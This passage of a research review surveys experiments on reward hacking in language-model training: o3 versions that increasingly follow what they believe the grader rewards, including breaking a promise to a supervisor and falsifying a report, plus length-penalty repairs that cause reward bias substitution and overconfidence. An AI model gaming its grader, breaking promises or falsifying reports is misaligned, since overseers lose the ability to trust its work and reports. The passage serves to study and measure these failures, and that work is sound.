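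The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write in whichever style they believe the grader prefers, that belief is affecting their behaviour. The documents have to give the grader and users different preferences because a model that learns only about the grader's taste could reasonably assume that users share it.

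Højmark and colleagues did this for three features of coding style and for every pair among four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. In conflicts between the grader and each of the other three, later versions of the model followed the grader more. Results for pairs without the grader changed much less, so later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on two of the other main tests.

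The promise task was also a more serious test. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but then can't complete its coding assignment without that tool. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
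|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even without the documents, so most of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Its good behaviour after learning this seems to have depended on a belief about the reward, which could be wrong or change. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that tempts the model to falsify a report.

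To check the method, they trained models to please a known party and tested whether the measurement identified that party. It usually did, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tested models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

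A model that follows the grader can be harmless while the grader is right, and its answers may look the same as those of a model that follows the user. The answers differ when the grader is wrong. A habit such as adding a certain word helps only with a grader that rewards that word, but a model that can guess what each grader will reward may be able to exploit many different errors.

### Weights, selection and prompts

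A developer can also optimize against a grader without changing the model's weights, by selecting the best of several answers or by rewriting the prompt. Wahi compares these two methods with changing the weights, using mathematics and published results but no new experiments on language models.

Suppose a judge passes any answer that contains a certain phrase, and the model uses that phrase in one of every 10,000 answers. If a developer picks the best of 16 answers, at least one will contain the phrase for only about 0.16% of questions. In training that generates 500,000 answers, the model will produce the phrase about 50 times even at the starting rate, and each time the reward makes the phrase more likely. Rewriting the prompt can put the phrase in every answer at once, if the person or program doing the rewriting tries it.

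This doesn't make selection the safest method in general. If the phrase appears in one answer in ten, the best of 16 will include it 81% of the time without any training. Wahi shows that a method's distance from the starting model does not determine how badly it exploits the judge. A method can move far without exploiting the judge if it moves in directions where the judge is accurate, while a small move can exploit the judge if it is towards an error that is already common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a study by Zhou in which training against an LLM judge inflated scores, and picking the best of several answers from the untrained model reproduced the inflation.

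The evidence on prompts comes from Wahi's production system. Besides the prompt edit that adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, Wahi reports that wrong labels once led the system to delete correct compliance rules from its prompt, which made the system worse. These two cases can't show how often prompt optimization goes wrong. A bad edit affects every later input until someone removes it, but people can read the prompt and restore an earlier version. They can also restore an older copy of a model, but they can't read a change spread over billions of weights.

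### Why the gap grew in some runs and not others

The amount of training explains only part of the difference. The warm tone took over within about 70 steps, while the leaky Python tests did no measurable harm in 400 and the share of false passes did not grow in 800. This comparison is rough, because a step can involve different numbers of answers in different experiments. But the length of a run matters when interpreting one in which nothing went wrong. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at step 400, both self-praise runs would have looked safe, and they would have found hacking in four settings instead of six.

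A more important difference is whether a trick works on many prompts, like using a persuasive style or a rewarded phrase, or only on one, like exploiting a missing test in a Python problem.

| Experiment | Could one trick work on many prompts? | Proxy gap | Separate measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, convincing arguments or programs that pass simple tests | Grew | Barely changed |
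| Wang and colleagues, six settings | Yes, a word, tone, format or self-praise | Grew | Below the starting level in four, slightly above it in two |
| Wang and colleagues, two settings | Yes, but the model rarely produced it | No clear growth | Stayed close to the rewarded score |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Mostly not; each leak was in one problem's tests | Present from the start, roughly constant | Rose slightly |

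A grader's average error rates don't capture this difference. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a theory by Rad and colleagues in which training makes wrong answers more common if Youden's J is below zero and less common if it is above zero. The Python tests fit the theory reasonably well, since J was positive and false passes did not spread. But J can fall during training. For Label B in the earlier example, it drops from 0.8 to 0 once every answer has the feature.

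The model also has to be able to produce the trick. The bias involving the three-part format spread slowly because Qwen3-4B struggled with that format, but a stronger model might not. Wang and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Zhang trained only models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A small model can fail to exploit an error that a current frontier model would find quickly, so the reassuring Python result applies to small models and short problems. More capable models may also be able to improve more without the trick, which could make them less likely to use it. None of these experiments tests which effect is larger.

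Before training, developers can estimate some of these risks by checking how often the starting model shows a feature, whether the feature is more common in good answers, and how reliably the model can produce it on request. When the label comes from tests, they can run a sample of passing programs on a larger test suite. These checks work best for errors that developers already suspect. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had no warning of the errors, and developers who read a few answers to check whether training worked may make the same mistakes.

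## Can a known bias be removed without creating another?

When developers know that a reward model overvalues something, such as length, they usually try to subtract it from the score. They take an audit sample of answers and estimate how much the score rises with length when the other measured features stay the same. They then remove that amount:

repaired score = score − (points per token × number of tokens)

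Suppose a reward model gives 2 extra points for every 100 tokens. Subtracting those points lowers a 300-token answer from 9 to 3 and a 100-token answer from 6 to 4, so the shorter answer now scores higher. To check the correction, developers estimate the effect of length again from the corrected scores. On the same audit sample, the estimate will be zero because they chose the amount to subtract to make it zero.

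*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check leaves out what happens when a policy trains on the repaired score. Training still rewards the policy for scoring highly, and it may do so through another feature that the reward model overvalues. The paper calls this reward bias substitution. Risk tools have a similar problem. If a developer removes neighbourhood from the inputs, the count of past arrests will still reflect local policing.

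### A length penalty that made answers worse

To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, against Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public set of chatbot requests. The reward was

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ, the number of points deducted for 100 extra tokens, to 0, 4 or 8. At each level they trained four policies with different random seeds, twelve in all, for 600 steps each. They then gave the policies multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU and open questions from TriviaQA. For each open question, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

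| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

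With the heavier penalty, accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points, while the model became slightly more confident and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this and called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left all these figures close to where they started, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. At λ = 4, most of the changes apart from length were not statistically significant. Tests showed no clear change in how often the model abandoned an answer when a user challenged it.

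The proposed explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty rewards the policy for dropping hedges. This adds to an existing incentive, since earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to answers that express more confidence, and sometimes score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 points of that 19-point increase came from the fall in accuracy. A penalty that only damaged the model's ability to answer open questions could have produced a similar result. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, and they used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts. They also cite work by Miao and colleagues in which a similar length penalty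 made other models refuse too cautiously, which is almost the opposite problem.

### Why an audit sample can't tell success from failure

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a substitution and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on an audit sample. Suppose every answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, each measured on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only quality matters, but the reward model adds up all three. The repair removes length:

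original score = length + confidence + quality

repaired score = confidence + quality

In the audit sample, the three features are uncorrelated. Four developers now use these scores to train four different starting policies. In a policy's own answers, length may go together with confidence or quality, and training that rewards length will also raise whatever goes with it. With a KL penalty of strength 1, removing the reward for length therefore has these effects:

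change in confidence = −(correlation between length and confidence)

change in quality = −(correlation between length and quality)

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Improvement with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
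| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Length falls by the same amount in all four cases. In the last, the policy's longer answers tended to be better, so rewarding length had unintentionally improved the answers somewhat.

All four developers have the same audit sample, with the same answers, original scores, repaired scores and true quality, so any statistic they calculate from it will be the same. Knowing the true quality of every audited answer doesn't help, because the outcome depends on how the features occur together in a different set of answers. Adding more features to the audit doesn't help either.

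In the paper's example, confidence falls. The table reverses the sign of one correlation so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment. The paper counts any change in another irrelevant feature as substitution, even one a developer might welcome, so the label alone doesn't show that a new bias has appeared.

The proof shows that no audit score can always separate these outcomes, but a score may still predict them fairly well. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. If the audited answers come from the starting policy, developers can estimate the outcome better by giving more weight to the answers that training would favour. This estimate becomes unreliable if the trained policy produces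 answers that the starting policy rarely produced.

Length and sycophancy are correlated in real answers. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy in some models, although it had no clear effect on the model in the experiment.

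### Measuring the trained policy's own answers

The last two columns of the table distinguish the four outcomes. A developer can fill them in by training one policy on the original score and another on the repaired score, then comparing the quality and the other features of their answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison always identifies the outcome, though this follows almost directly from their definitions of the outcomes. The comparison is difficult in practice because the developer needs to know the true quality of the new answers and have a complete list of the features that could go wrong.

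They applied part of this test to two published repairs for length bias, using five reward models to each pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One repair, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of score against length across all the answers and subtracts it from the scores. On a set of general requests, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. After the repair, four of the five models tended to score shorter answers higher on these requests, while all five tended to score longer answers higher on mathematics problems.

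The selected answers to general requests got slightly better for two reward models and slightly worse for two others, with no clear change for the fifth. On mathematics, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one model and changed by less than a percentage point for the rest. The researchers used the repair's default strength, so tuning it for each reward model might have helped.

The other repair, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. It improved the selected answers to general requests for four reward models and made them worse for one. (Three of the researchers who ran this comparison had also helped to develop that repair.)

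Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on repairs, and none reported enough evidence to show that its repair had succeeded. In five, including the two they had retested, quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better answers from the trained or selected policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

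Some of the repairs that lack evidence probably worked, but the failures show how easily a repair can go too far. Bu and colleagues tested a reward model trained on data balanced for length, and the policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. An LLM judge preferred these answers in 25% of comparisons and the alternative in 45%. Their method, which lets length count when the prompt calls for detail, won 37% of comparisons with the unrepaired version and lost 28%.

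### Combining judges

Using several judges with different biases might cancel some of those biases without anyone having to identify them. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, combining two judges in three ways.

The simplest was a plain average. The second gave more weight to the more confident judge. A judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers read the probability that it assigns to each rating. They then calculate

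confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, so its confidence is 1. The other is split evenly between 2 and 4, so its average rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its confidence is 0.5. The confidence-weighted average is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

The third method drops answers on which the judges strongly disagree. For the medical questions, this meant a difference of more than 1.2 points. A dropped answer receives the average reward of the other answers to that prompt, so it has no direct effect on training.

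| Judge or judges used in training | Score on the medical benchmark HealthBench |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

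The plain average did worse than DeepSeek alone, and confidence weighting did worse than either of the judges it combined. The best result came from both weighting ratings by confidence and dropping disagreements. DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini together scored only 0.295 when disagreements were dropped but ratings were left unweighted.

The method also depends on a good choice of threshold. On 1,000 of the medical questions, the researchers tried four thresholds with Gemini and DeepSeek, and three of the four did worse than dropping nothing. They chose the best threshold using questions from the same benchmark as the main result, which may slightly inflate that result. On science questions, the combined method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs. The researchers used GPT-4o mini both to train some of the policies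 and to mark the medical answers, but the combined method still came first when a judge from another company marked them.

Combining judges takes at least twice as many judge calls, and the weighting needs rating probabilities, which Gemini did not provide. Combining can reduce errors specific to one judge. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biases the judges share remain, and that the filter may discard an answer in which only one judge noticed a safety problem.

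Their own results show a bias toward long answers that several judges share. Only 4% of the starting model's answers reached 4,000 characters. After training with a single judge, the share was between 16% and 97%, depending on which of four judges was used. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the share from 43% to 0.2% and slightly raised the medical score, from 0.296 to 0.314. That result is more encouraging than the Llama experiment, but GPT-4o mini supplied both the reward and the score, and a check for overconfidence would still be necessary.

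### Collecting expert feedback during training

A correction estimated before training goes out of date as the policy changes, so developers can keep getting expert feedback on the policy's latest answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this with Qwen3-8B writing short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 writing plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, writing detailed comments and scoring each piece out of 100. A copy of the weaker model served as the proxy, providing rewards between rounds of expert feedback.

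The benchmark was a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which gained 39 points on stories and 18 on plans. Training on the uncorrected proxy achieved 8% of that gain on stories and 39% on plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

| How the expert's feedback updated the proxy | Share of the possible gain, stories | Share of the possible gain, plans |
|---|---|---|
| New grading instructions or examples | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
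| Fine-tuning on the feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Changing the grading instructions helped with stories but did no better than the uncorrected proxy on plans. Later revisions of the story rubric brought little further improvement. Fine-tuning worked much better when the proxy learned from the expert's comments. When it learned only from the scores, each update improved its agreement with the expert, but overoptimization returned within 200 training steps. Ye and Benton also found overoptimization hard to reverse, so developers need to catch it early.

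Going by the paper's ratios, even with 20 times fewer reviews, the method would still need about 7,500 for the stories, or 1,250 hours of work if a human expert took ten minutes over each one. The researchers tried to save effort by choosing the samples on which the proxy was least certain or disagreed most with the expert, but this worked no better than choosing at random.

Regular feedback can correct errors that appear only in the trained policy's answers, which a fixed audit sample would miss. It can't correct the expert's own errors, and in this study the expert was a language model whose scores counted as the truth. Even the training used to define the maximum gain eventually collapsed into a narrow range of outputs, and the researchers had to choose the stopping point by hand. They ran only one or two seeds for each method.

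### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty can limit the damage even from errors that all the graders share, because developers don't need to know what the errors are to use it. It also limits improvement, including the large changes a policy may need to correct mistakes from earlier training. The runs with the length penalty all included a KL penalty, and accuracy still fell.

Some biases need very little movement. If a policy uses a favoured phrase in 10% of its answers and training raises this to 90%, with no other change, the KL divergence is

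0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

Picking the best of 16 answers produces slightly more divergence, 1.84, so a limit that allows this also allows the phrase to spread to nearly every answer. Limits on divergence work better against outputs the starting policy rarely produces than against bad habits it already has, except where the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

### What a developer needs to measure

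Lamparth and colleagues recommend several measurements before anyone calls a repair successful. Most of them apply equally to judge ensembles and expert feedback.

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| True quality of answers from policies trained with and without the repair | Whether the repair helped |
| Length, confidence, sycophancy and other suspect features in the same answers | Whether another bias grew |
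| Results at several strengths of the repair | Whether a weaker version would have worked better |
| The spread of the reward scores before and after the repair | Whether the policy is simply optimizing less or more |
| Results with at least two different starting policies | Whether success depends on the starting policy |
| Results when different people or models label the audit sample | Whether the repair depends on who supplied the labels |

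The spread of the scores matters because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. A repair that shrinks the scores may therefore seem to reduce a bias only because the policy has trained less. Measuring ranking accuracy won't reveal this, since halving the scores leaves their order unchanged.

The measure of quality has to be independent of the graders that supplied the reward, and any new tests for code have to accept correct patches as well as reject wrong ones. Gold labels for 200 answers from each policy would be enough to detect the 15-point fall in the length experiment, but not one of a few points.

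Developers also need more than one training run. Each policy in the length experiment answered 1,000 open questions, which alone would give a margin of error of about 3 points. But the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 ran from 29% to 52%, so most of the uncertainty came from differences between the four runs. A single run might have shown either a small drop in accuracy or a severe one.

If all these results are good, the developer can say the repair improved quality without increasing any other measured bias. An unmeasured feature could still have changed, so it is also worth reading a sample of the highest-scoring answers.
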